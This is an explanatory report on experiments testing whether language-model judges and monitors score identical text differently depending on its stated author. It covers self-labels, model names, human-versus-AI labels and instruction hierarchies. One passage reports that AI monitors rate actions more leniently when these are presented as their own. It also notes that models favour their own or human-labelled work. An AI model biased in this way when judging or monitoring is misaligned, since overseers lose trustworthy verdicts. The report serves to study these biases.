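# Do language models weigh identical text differently depending on who supposedly wrote it?

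## What it means for a model to weigh a text by its source

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further on conversations. Much of the text these models process is attributed to a particular author, such as a user, a stranger who sent an email, another model, or the model itself. This report is about whether models treat identical text differently depending on its stated author.

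This question matters in practice because models now process a great deal of one another's output. An LLM judge is a language model that scores a text against a written rubric or picks the better of two texts. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) lists essay grading, the screening of job applications and code review among the uses of such judges. Judges have known faults unrelated to authorship; *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that they favour an answer for its place in a list or for its length. A monitor is a model that checks another model's actions, or its own, for errors or harm. If a name alone changes the verdict of a judge or a monitor, that verdict no longer depends only on the text or action under review.

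### Roles and turns

A language model receives a chat as one continuous sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that software stores the chat as a list of messages, each with a role and some content, then joins them, usually adding special markers to show where one speaker stops and another starts. These markers vary by model, even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were built from the same base model. Mistral's format puts markers around the user's messages but not the assistant's, while Zephyr's puts a marker naming the speaker before every message. To get a reply, the software typically adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

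OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, defines the role as the field that "specifies the source of each message". System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the end user, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from a program such as a search engine or a calculator. Other schemes put developer messages under the system role. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for model inputs, has four chat roles (system, user, assistant and tool) and assigns each message exactly one.

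The application assigns each message a role, which can be wrong about who wrote it. OpenAI states that developers may send "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated, and that the user role also serves as a catch-all for data. Developers routinely write the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from them as if they were its own. A sentence in the assistant's turn may therefore not have come from the model, a fact that experimenters use heavily.

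### How a source reaches the model

The simplest way to tell a model who wrote a text is a source label, a statement in the prompt that may be true or false. Chae and colleagues told judges that an item was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model", and named no model so that a brand's reputation couldn't affect the results. Such labels are easy to write, but it is hard to change the attribution without changing anything else. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) credits the same wrong answer either to a "verified source", in a note before the question, or to a user who claims to be a domain expert and adds the answer after the question. Because these prompts also differ in wording and position, the paper includes a simpler version that keeps the claim word for word and changes only the line identifying the speaker.

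A text's placement, meaning the part of the conversation it appears in, can imply an author without naming one. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong intermediate step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning. They either left it only there or also repeated it in a user message, a tool result or a block of stored memory, then asked the model to audit the work. With the most effective of these outside placements, the share of cases in which the model explicitly rejected the error rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in the ten of twelve model-and-task pairings where the change was statistically significant. Some of the rise may be due to repetition, because these versions contain the error twice and the baseline contains it once.

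Style can reveal a text's source even when an experimenter removes every label, because the vocabulary, rhythm and choice of material may carry traces of the author. Chae and colleagues tried to eliminate these traces by having models select sentences instead of writing them. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed pool of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated the task thirty times. A simple classifier that compared each selection with its five nearest neighbours still identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

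Style is much harder to study than labels or placement because an experimenter can't change it without changing the text, and usually the text's quality too. If a model grading essays gives its own higher marks than another model's, the cause may be self-preference (favouring its own text beyond what quality explains), or its essays may be better.

### Rating, believing and obeying

A model can rate a text's quality, believe a claim in it, or obey an instruction in it, and the source should play a different role in each case. Here, rating means giving a score, believing means assigning a probability or choosing an answer, and obeying means taking an action. Researchers can record all of these outputs without assuming that the model has an inner life.

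A text's source should usually not affect a rating of its quality, since a story's coherence depends on the story, but this varies with what exactly the prompt asks for. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) gave 40 model versions the same proposed answers under different labels. Ratings averaged 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the label credited the model itself rather than another assistant. The scale measured reliability, which is closer to belief than to literary merit, so a model with good grounds to trust its own answers over those of an unnamed assistant could produce such a gap without any mistake. In a separate task, 34 versions had the chance to correct wrong answers, and they corrected all of them under either label. With no errors left uncorrected, that test could not have revealed a small effect, but it does show why a shift in ratings is poor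 evidence about what a model will do with the answer afterwards.

For belief, source often should matter, and probability theory gives the amount. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and the model gives B a probability of 20%. A source then names B. If the source is right 90% of the time, whichever option is correct, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on B by 0.9/0.1:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}=2.25$$

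Odds of 2.25 to 1 are a probability of about 69%, so the model should now answer B. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the multiplier is 1.5, the odds become 0.375, and the probability of B rises to only about 27%, so the model should be less confident in A but still choose it. In this example, the model should switch to B only if the source is right more than 80% of the time.

Deferring to a source is therefore an error only when the model defers more than the source's reliability warrants. Ignoring a source that is right 90% of the time is also an error. With four options instead of two, a source's errors are spread over three wrong answers, so its naming B is stronger evidence. If the errors fall evenly, the source that is right 60% of the time now raises the probability of B from 20% to about 53%. The calculation also assumes that the source's mistakes are independent of the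 model's. A model's own earlier answer badly violates this assumption, because it came from the same network and usually from the same evidence, so seeing it again should change the probability very little.

Researchers call it authority deference when a model accepts a claim because it is credited to an expert or a trusted source, and sycophancy when a model agrees with a person because that person said it. Judging either against the standard above requires a figure for the source's reliability. The phrase "verified source" doesn't give one, so a model that changes its answer after reading it has not necessarily reasoned badly. There is stronger evidence of an error when the model was nearly certain beforehand, or when a weak credential changes its answer as much as a strong one.

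An assistant must consider the source of an instruction when deciding whether to obey it. If it gave web pages the same authority as its user, anyone who could publish a web page could control it. Developers therefore train models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions take precedence in a conflict. In OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages; assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority of their own. The current version dates from October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged".

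Knowing a text's source is not enough to determine whether it contains an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes an assistant whose system message forbids it to share project details with outsiders. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user has asked for a summary of new emails, the question is data, and the assistant should report it. If the user has asked the assistant to respond to new emails, the same question from the same sender becomes a request to disclose the date, and the system message overrides it.

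Developers want the markers that separate speakers to determine whose instructions a model follows, but to have no effect when the same model grades an essay. Training a model to rely on these markers for the first task might well lead it to rely on them for the second.

### The fixed-text experiment

The basic experiment keeps the text the same, changes only the stated source, and compares the results with a blind condition, in which the model is told nothing about the author. The text has to match exactly, because even a stray space or a reordered list can change a model's output. Satla and Nagaraj deleted the line that names the author and kept a comparison only if the remaining text was identical byte for byte. Chen and colleagues checked a digital fingerprint of the planted claim on every trial and discarded any trial that failed the check.

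A blind condition, in which the judge sees no label, shows whether a label raises or lowers the score. Without it, if a judge gives a text 5 under its own name and 4 under another's, the first label may have raised the score, the second may have lowered it, or both. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, each judge first saw one unlabelled selection of story elements at a time and gave it a whole number from 1 to 7 for originality, dimensionality, coherence and tellability, with a short justification. It rated each selection three times, with the elements and criteria in a fresh order each time. The researchers then compared the same judge's scores under true and false labels with this baseline.

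Human readers also judge a text differently depending on who they are told wrote it. Haverals and Martin asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style. The readers chose the machine-written passage 55.3% of the time when neither passage had an authorship label, 47.8% when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the labels were swapped.

Studies report results in several units. One is the average shift in points on a scale, which can look smaller or larger than it is. For example, the 0.105-point shift in the study by Satla and Nagaraj would result if about one rating in ten went up by a full point and the rest didn't change. How much of the scale a judge uses also matters. Two of the ten judges that Chae and colleagues tested, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their scores on two adjacent numbers for every criterion, which leaves little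 room for a label's effect to show.

A difference in percentage points is one rate minus another. The readers' rate rose from 47.8% to 61.5%, an increase of 13.7 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms. The starting rate limits how much a rate can rise. Claude Sonnet 4 already rejected 53.3% of the planted arithmetic errors when Chen and colleagues left them in its own reasoning, so changing the role could have added at most 46.7 points.

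The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that a model changes to the wrong answer it is shown. It captures changes that can cancel out in an accuracy score. Satla and Nagaraj ran a test with no source involved, changing only the letters attached to the answer options. GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 both before and after, but eleven of its answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Four answers also changed when the researchers sent the identical original prompt again, so some flips in any experiment are noise, and a careful study measures how many.

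A flip rate of zero is not ideal either. The model is not told that the suggested answer is wrong, and a source that is right 90% of the time should sometimes change the model's answer. A model that ignored every source would have a flip rate of zero, but it would also gain nothing from correct suggestions. A flip rate is therefore more informative when reported with the number of wrong answers that a source helped correct.

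## Experiments that label a text as the model's own or another model's

In a label experiment, researchers tell a judge model that it wrote a text, or that another model did, and compare the scores it gives. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng ran an early version in *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024). They swapped the source labels on fixed summaries, and for some models and datasets the judges' preferences reversed too. However, model-written summaries also carry their authors' style, so the wording may have given those judges a clue to the real author that contradicted the label. Chae and colleagues removed that clue by having ten models select ready-made story elements.

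### Scores without labels

In the blind experiment, each of the ten models judged all 300 selections three times, or 9,000 runs in total. Seven models scored their own selections higher on average than the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, averaging 4.88 for its own and 3.79 for the rest. The gaps for GPT-5.5 (0.86 points) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.51) were also statistically significant. Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored their own selections significantly lower, by 0.67 and 0.90 points.

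These raw gaps are weak evidence of self-preference, because some models simply made better selections. Nearly every judge ranked Kimi's among the best, so Kimi's high scores for its own work may have been deserved. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\beta_S\cdot\text{self}+u_{\text{judge}}+u_{\text{selector}}+u_{\text{selection}}$$

Here *self* is 1 when a judge scores its own selection and 0 otherwise. The *u* terms account for how strict the judge is, how good the selector's choices usually are, and how good the particular selection is. The coefficient β<sub>S</sub> is then the extra credit judges give their own selections. With all ten judges, it was 0.181 points. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost the same scores to everything, it was 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

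Excluding judges because of how they scored is open to objection, so the researchers also kept all ten and let the size of the effect vary by judge. The average stayed at 0.181, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, which includes both zero and some fairly large preferences. The judges differed widely, so this result counts against a self-preference shared by all ten models, but particular models could still have one.

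### The same selection under two labels

For the labelled experiment, Chae and colleagues looked for pairs consisting of one selection by the judge and one by another model that the judge had scored almost equally when blind. The two averages had to be within 0.25 points, and the scores on each criterion within one point. This gave 40 pairs for each judge. The judge then scored every selection on its own, under a label calling it "your own selection" and under a label crediting "another language model", so half of the labels were false. Ten judges, 40 pairs, four combinations of label and true source, and three repetitions make 4,800 runs. The average scores were:

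| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by more than 0.4 points, while the true source changed it by at most 0.02. The small effect of the true source was expected because the researchers had matched the pairs to be equal. False labels worked as well as true ones, which is more informative because a judge that recognised its own selections would have had reason to discount a false label. The scores show no sign of such discounting.

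The gap was largest for dimensionality, or how far the story elements depend on one another (0.57 points), and for originality (0.53). It was smaller for tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29). Coherence is probably the easiest of the four to check against the text, since it depends on whether the elements contradict each other. Labels may therefore matter more for qualities that are harder to check.

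All ten judges gave higher scores under the self-label than under the other-label, but they differed in how the gap arose. The next table compares each judge's labelled scores with its blind scores. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Judge | Change under "your own selection" | Change under "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13* | −0.52* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30* | −0.34* |
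| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18* | −0.44* |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15* | −0.39* |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08* | −0.27* |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13* | −0.20* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44* | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28* | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19* | −0.38* |

Six judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, GPT-5.5 did only the second, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both sets of scores. A judge's blind scores did not reliably predict how it reacted to labels. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, scored its own selections lowest relative to others when blind, yet had the widest gap between its scores under the two labels.

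The difference in scores between the two labels is firmer evidence than how much one label raised scores and the other lowered them relative to the blind prompt. This is because the self-label's opening sentence also described the selection as "most useful for writing a single fictional narrative". The blind prompt didn't include that remark, which could have affected the scores by itself.

Labels affected judgments of ordinary prose too. In a follow-up, the ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them all in a uniform style. On scales from 1 to 10, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points, its novelty by 0.24 and its excitement by 0.21, but lowered its feasibility by 0.12. Favouritism alone would not explain the lower feasibility score. The judges may treat novelty and feasibility as a trade-off,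 so that a label that raises one lowers the other, but the experiment did not test this.

### Ratings and corrections

A shift of 0.4 points can reorder a ranking of close competitors, but it may not affect a decision to accept or reject, which changes only if the score crosses a threshold. Suppose a model replaces any answer it rates below 4, and a self-label adds 0.1 points. A wrong answer rated 2 rises to 2.1, and the model still replaces it. The label changes the decision only for answers rated from 3.9 up to 4. The number of changed decisions depends on how many answers are rated close to the threshold, so it can't be worked out from the average shift in ratings alone.

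The 0.105-point advantage that Satla and Nagaraj found for self-labelled answers has a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.157. Compared with answers from an undisclosed source, the self-label raised ratings by about 0.06 points and the other-label lowered them by about 0.05, though the interval for the other-label effect includes zero. Individual models could differ a lot from the average. GPT-4o-mini gave 4.34 under its own label, 4.30 with no source disclosed and 3.93 under another assistant's label, so almost all of its gap came from lower ratings under the other assistant's label.

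In the correction task, the 34 versions corrected the wrong answer in all 2,109 replies, about half of them under each label. This is a ceiling effect, and it could hide even a large relative difference between the labels. If a self-label doubled the chance of keeping a wrong answer from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, an experiment of this size would most likely still record no failures. Satla and Nagaraj gave no confidence interval for the difference, because resampling a set of zeros can only produce more zeros. They also ran the task at a sampling temperature of zero instead of 0.7, which makes a model's output less random, and the correction rate was 99.5% under both labels.

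Their test on 60 public questions left more room for mistakes. The questions come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, and include the 50 on which GPT-4o scored 39 without a suggested answer. In one question, a meeting has moved to tomorrow, 10/16/1924, and the model has to give today's date. The prompt includes the proposed answer 09/17/1924 and either tells the model "You provided this candidate answer", attributes it to another assistant, or doesn't disclose the source. Some requests asked the model to rate the proposed answer, and others asked for a final answer. Some proposed answers were right and others were wrong.

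The researchers tested three groups of model versions with different settings. Each figure below is the result when the text was labeled as the model's own minus the result when it was labeled as another model's, with its 95% interval.

| Group | Rating of wrong proposals (points out of 7) | Final accuracy after a wrong proposal (percentage points) | Final accuracy after a right proposal (percentage points) |
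|---|---|---|---|
| 18 versions, temperature 0 | +0.10 (0.04 to 0.18) | +0.11 (−1.25 to 1.45) | +1.46 (0.40 to 2.71) |
| 10 versions, temperature 0 | −0.05 (−0.26 to 0.14) | +1.48 (−0.99 to 4.25) | +2.15 (−0.27 to 5.40) |
| 13 versions, temperature not set | +0.04 (0.01 to 0.09) | +0.21 (−0.82 to 1.41) | +0.42 (−0.08 to 1.05) |

After a wrong proposal, accuracy was slightly higher under the self-label in all three groups, though every interval for the difference includes zero. Accuracy would have been lower if self-labels made models hold on to their mistakes. In the group of 18, whose ratings favoured self-labelled answers, a loss of much more than one percentage point is unlikely given the interval. The same group kept right answers slightly more often under the self-label. That could be a real effect on decisions, but it is one of many comparisons in the paper, and a general reluctance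 to abandon self-labelled answers should also have reduced corrections of wrong answers.

These 18 versions corrected wrong answers less often when the source was named than when it was undisclosed, by 1.4 percentage points under the self-label and 1.7 points under the other-label. Naming any source may have made a wrong answer slightly more persuasive. The other two groups showed no clear effect of this kind.

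Satla and Nagaraj offer two explanations for ratings that shift without a matching change in corrections. The label may affect only the rating the model reports, or it may also affect the model's choices but be outweighed by strong evidence in the question. To distinguish between these explanations, they propose repeating the test with questions of varying difficulty.

An earlier experiment on uncertain questions supports the idea that strong evidence can mask an effect on choices. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They set the difficulty so that the model would be right about three-quarters of the time. The model then answered again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by a placeholder. In most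 conditions it also received advice from a fictional second model. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the prompt credited the first answer to another model, the rates were 33.2% when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it.

This is roughly the reverse of Bayesian updating, since a model's own earlier answer gives it little new evidence. However, the experiment tested a stronger cue than a label alone, because the visible answer also appeared in the model's own turn.

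Authorship seems to matter less when a model can check an answer. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on drafts whose compliance with instructions could be verified. The model that wrote a draft rejected good fixes to it about as often as other models did.

### Real model names

A label that names a real model can influence a judge through that model's reputation as well as through whether the text is presented as the judge's own, and the two influences can point in opposite directions. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. The same models then voted for the best post on each title and scored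 every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They did this with no labels, with true labels, and with two sets of false labels that rotated the three names.

Without labels, each model gave its own posts between 45% and 50% of its votes. Gemini gave its own posts 11.3% of its votes when they were correctly labeled and 51.4% when they were labeled as Claude's. Claude gave its own posts 60% of its votes when they were correctly labeled and 18.5% when they were labeled as Gemini's. Posts generally received more votes when labeled as Claude's and fewer when labeled as Gemini's, even when Gemini was the judge.

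Saraf and colleagues write that, under the first set of false labels, judges favoured posts they believed to be their own. Their examples don't support this, because Gemini favoured posts labelled as Claude's and Claude favoured posts labelled as ChatGPT's. Claude's reputation explains Gemini's votes better. When Claude is the judge, reputation and self-preference both predict more votes for posts labelled "Claude", so either could explain why its votes for its own posts rose from 46.7% to 60% under true labels.

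Labels moved votes by up to 50 percentage points but quality scores by at most 12. The threshold effect that separates ratings from corrections may also explain this difference, because when a judge rates two posts almost equally, a small change in either rating can switch its vote.

In tests, newer models did not consistently score a text higher when it carried their own name. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon score four documents he had written on a ten-point scale, and changed only the filename, for example to "Document_from_Claude.md". Across 10,944 scores, Claude scored documents bearing its own family's name an average of 0.10 points lower than those bearing a rival's, GPT scored them 0.04 lower, and Gemini scored them 0.05 higher.

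The effects on some individual documents were much larger than these averages. Claude scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, but an extract from a book 0.56 points lower. The effect also depended on how the document reached the model. When Popov included the exam answer in the prompt, Claude's average score rose from 3.56 with a neutral filename to 4.25 with Claude's name. The same change of filename moved the score from 5.57 to 5.58 when another Claude model passed on the text, and lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when the model opened an uploaded file. Popov also tested 90 texts written by models and found some self-preference, though the effect of the label still varied from text to text.

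### Telling a model which model it is

A model's name works as a self-label only if the model has information about what it is called. Chat websites usually supply this in a hidden system message. Programs that use the same model through an application programming interface (API) may not, and then the model can be wrong about its own name. Popov did not tell the judges in the prompt which models they were, and Saraf and colleagues do not report telling theirs. Some judges in these two studies may therefore have treated their own name like any other model's name.

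Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found this problem by accident in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave models a list of positive and negative words, such as "love" and "war", and asked them to write one of two model names after each. On its public website, GPT-4o paired its own name with the positive words and Gemini's with the negative ones for 98% of the items. Through the API, the figure was 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

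The researchers then added a line to the system message telling the model which model it was. With the line "You are ChatGPT", GPT-4o's figure rose to 94%. When told it was Gemini, its figure fell to 0.2%, meaning it put Gemini's name with almost every positive word. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same reversal when told it was Claude. When told it was ChatGPT, its preference for the name "Gemini" disappeared but did not reverse. In most of these tests, the preference followed the identity the model was given, whether or not it was true.

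Reputation can't fully explain this, because the effect also appeared with "Kingo", a model that Lehr and colleagues made up. Mentioning a name isn't enough to produce the effect either, because the line "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the preference for ChatGPT and often strengthened the preference for the rival.

The assigned identity also affected judgments that resemble real decisions. In one test, GPT-4o rated candidates for a marketing job whose profiles praised one AI model and dismissed another. When the system message identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it gave the candidate who praised GPT 5.17 out of 7 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When the message identified it as Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12 respectively. Each profile was identical in the two conditions, so these shifts of about 0.1 points came from the assigned identity. The researchers ran twelve such comparisons,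 involving job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, and found a statistically significant effect of identity in eleven. This is evidence that models favour things associated with their assigned identity, but it is only indirect evidence about authorship, because praising a model is different from being written by it.

Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not simply playing a role, because the preference survived an added instruction to be neutral and unbiased. This does not rule out role-play, because a model could produce text that sounds neutral while still writing as a company's assistant would, including speaking well of the company's products. They also point out that models paired words like "me" with positive words even when the system message gave them no identity. This makes deliberate role-play less likely, but a model could have picked up the association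 from human writing, in which people tend to describe themselves favourably. Under either explanation, one line in a system message can shift a model's evaluations.

### Limits of stated authorship

Experiments with labels can't measure whether a model would recognise its own unlabelled work, because the label names an author. Chae and colleagues suggest that recognition and labels may have similar effects, since both mark a text as the judge's own, but they did not test this. Their selections gave judges few clues to authorship. A false label might be less effective on long prose in a style the judge could recognise.

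A model whose ratings barely change with the label may still favor its own actions, so testing only the label's wording can miss this bias. In *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, monitors gave nearly the same ratings whether the prompt said "rate your action" or "rate this action from another model", but they were more lenient when the conversation itself presented an action as their own.

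The direction of a shift also depends on which sources the experiment compares. A judge that favours itself over "another language model" might still favour a human over both. The University of Zurich news article *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that models generally trust humans more than other AIs.

Finally, a shift in scores does not show why the label had an effect. If a judge's scores vary from run to run, learning that it once picked these 20 elements out of 200 gives it some evidence that they suit its own standards, and a careful judge might raise an uncertain score slightly. A bias in favour of anything called "your own" would produce the same increase. An experiment could separate the two explanations by stating how reliable the earlier choice was. If the prompt describes the choice as random, a judge that used the label as evidence should raise its score less, while a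 judge that favoured its own work should raise it just as much.

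## Experiments that label a text as human, AI or from a given country

A label can attribute a text to a person or a model, and it can add a detail about the person, such as nationality. Haverals and Martin compared plain human and AI labels using *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story in 99 styles. They took 30 of these exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's opening version in the same 30 styles.

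Judges saw Queneau's passage and GPT-4's together and chose the one that better matched the style. One condition gave no authorship labels. Another gave the true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", and a third swapped them. Judges chose GPT-4's passage at these rates:

| Condition | 13 models | 556 people |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 49.4% | 55.3% |
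| True labels | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 64.1% | 61.5% |
| Swapped minus true | 34.3 points | 13.7 points |

Every row uses the same passages, so a judge that ignored labels would choose GPT-4's equally often in each. The last row is the researchers' measure of pro-human bias. Each labelled condition changed both labels at once, so this measure can't separate how much the AI label hurt a passage from how much the human label helped. All 13 models favoured the human label, and each did so more strongly than the average person.

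Queneau's name may account for part of the models' larger effect. About 69% of the people had never heard of his book, while the models had probably processed a lot of text about it. The styles are also his, so labeling a passage as Queneau's marks it as the original, which is some reason to prefer it. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on models, using plainer labels. With "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", the models chose the AI passage 39.6% of the time under true labels and 62.7% under swapped ones, a gap of 23.1 points. With "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", the gap was 19.6 points.

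The researchers call these effects comparable to the original, and they are in the same direction. But 23.1 points is a third less than 34.3, so the names and wording probably mattered. The human participants never saw the plainer labels, so the finding that models are 2.5 times as biased as people applies only to the labels that mention Queneau.

A second study tested whether the effect depended on GPT-4's writing. Fourteen models each wrote all 30 exercises, and each judged every AI passage against Queneau's version, producing 17,596 valid judgments. The models chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels. The gap between swapped and true labels was 25.8 points overall and ranged from −6.7 to 70 points across the 196 pairings of judge and writer. Each pairing covered only 30 exercises, so chance explains some of that range.

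Swapping the labels changed the judge's choice in 32.5% of cases. The 25.8-point gap implies that the judge switched to the passage now labeled human in about 29% of cases, and to the passage now labeled AI in only about 3%. Random variation would cause about as many switches in each direction, so it explains little of the effect.

### Reasons that reverse with the label

The models also wrote a short explanation of each choice. For the science-fiction exercise, Claude Sonnet 4 compared Queneau's version, which is full of invented words such as "astrohelicoptering", with GPT-4's, which moves the bus ride to a space station. It praised the invented words and chose Queneau's version when the labels were correct, but when they were swapped, it called the same words a distraction and chose GPT-4's version for its realistic detail.

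Haverals and Martin measured how often judges reversed an argument when the labels were swapped. They compared 5,846 pairs of explanations, in which the same judge discussed the same two passages, once with true labels and once with swapped ones. Three models sorted the arguments into six criteria, and two people coded a sample of 98 pairs as a check. When both explanations used the same criterion, the judge used it to support different passages in 30.1% of cases for obedience to a formal rule, 25.4% for naturalness of voice, 13.1% for novelty and 9.0% for clarity. Depending on the criterion, 85% to 97% of these reversals favoured the passage labelled as human.

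The low figure for clarity fits the earlier finding by Chae and colleagues that labels changed coherence scores least. The high figure for formal rules is more surprising, because a reader can check such rules against the text. One exercise bans the letter "e". Wright's translation obeys the rule and GPT-4's version breaks it nine times, yet the models chose GPT-4's version in 28.9% of runs under true labels and 63.9% under swapped labels. Among people, the rate fell from 38.7% to 18.2%. Each of these four figures comes from fewer than 40 judgments. Models process tokens instead of letters and are known to be poor at spelling tasks. A label may therefore have more influence when the judge can't check the text, even if a person easily could.

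The models chose first and explained afterwards, so their explanations are weak evidence about what caused the choice. Reading a judge's reasons is also a poor way to check its verdict. When the choice reversed, at least one criterion reversed with it in 96% of cases, so the models gave supporting reasons for both verdicts.

### Why a choice can move further than a rating

A large change in choices can come from a small change in scores. Suppose a judge privately scores both passages and picks the higher. Let *q* be the AI passage's average lead without labels, *b* the number of points by which a human label beats an AI label, and *σ* the spread of the lead from one pair or run to the next. If that spread follows a normal distribution, then

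$$P(\text{AI passage chosen})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{q\pm b}{\sigma}\right)$$

with a minus sign for true labels and a plus sign for swapped ones. The function Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. Rates of 29.8% and 64.1% correspond to −0.53 and +0.36, which are 0.89 apart. Swapping the labels moves the lead by 2*b*, so *b* is about 0.45*σ*. If the lead typically varies by half a point on a seven-point scale, the human label is worth only about 0.22 points.

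The half-point spread is an assumption, since these judges gave no scores, but the calculation shows why a 34-point change in choices is not necessarily a bigger bias than a 0.4-point change in ratings. Swapping the labels also counts the label's advantage twice, once for each passage, while a separate rating counts it once. And a judge that sees both labels together can contrast them, unlike a judge that sees one text at a time.

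A choice is less sensitive to labels than a rating is when one text is clearly better. If the AI passage led by 2*σ* without labels, the same value of *b* would raise how often the judge chose it only from about 94% to 99%.

### Separate ratings of short stories

Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, collected separate ratings. ChatGPT wrote three short stories in Italian in the manner of the children's author Roald Dahl. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B) then filled in a questionnaire about each story, which the prompt credited to a human, an AI, or a human and an AI together. Each model did this 100 times for every story and label, or 3,600 times in total. The average answers to six of the questions were:

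| Question | Human | AI | Human and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful (1 to 7) | 5.34 | 4.92 | 5.25 |
| Exciting (1 to 7) | 3.21 | 2.55 | 3.14 |
| Could win a literary prize (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 2.35 | 2.71 |
| Should be taught in schools (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 3.64 | 3.90 |
| Contains violence (share of "yes") | 33.0% | 30.7% | 29.0% |
| Suitable for children (share of "yes") | 87.2% | 86.2% | 88.6% |

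The human label raised scores for beauty by 0.42 points, or 7% of the scale's range, and scores for the chance of a prize by 0.74 points, or 18.5%. A model has good reason to consider the author when predicting a prize, since a jury might well reject a machine-written entry, but it has much less reason to do so when rating beauty. Scores for inclusiveness were also higher under the human label (4.08 against 3.83), but that question included an instruction to consider "the stated authorship", and the models may simply have followed it.

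Labels made little difference to the answers to the yes-or-no questions. Rospocher and colleagues suggest this is because the presence of violence is more objective than beauty. The yes-or-no format may matter too, because GPT-4o-mini and Gemma consistently answered that the stories contained no violence, and a label with a small effect wouldn't change such a consistent answer.

The experiment used only three stories, all written by the same model. Repeating the questionnaire 100 times shows how consistently the models react to these stories, but not how they would react to others.

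### Agreement with political statements

Human and AI labels had much smaller effects when models rated their agreement with an opinion. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, including vaccination mandates, healthcare and Taiwan's sovereignty. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements, from 0 to 1 and with a brief explanation, under ten conditions:

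- no source
- "a person"
- a person from China, France or the US (three conditions)
- an unspecified language model
- each of the four models by name (four conditions)

Four judges, 4,800 statements and ten conditions make 192,000 ratings.

When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. The writers had been asked for the right position on each topic, so most of the texts expressed views that models tend to produce. With scores this high, a label could lower agreement much more than it could raise it.

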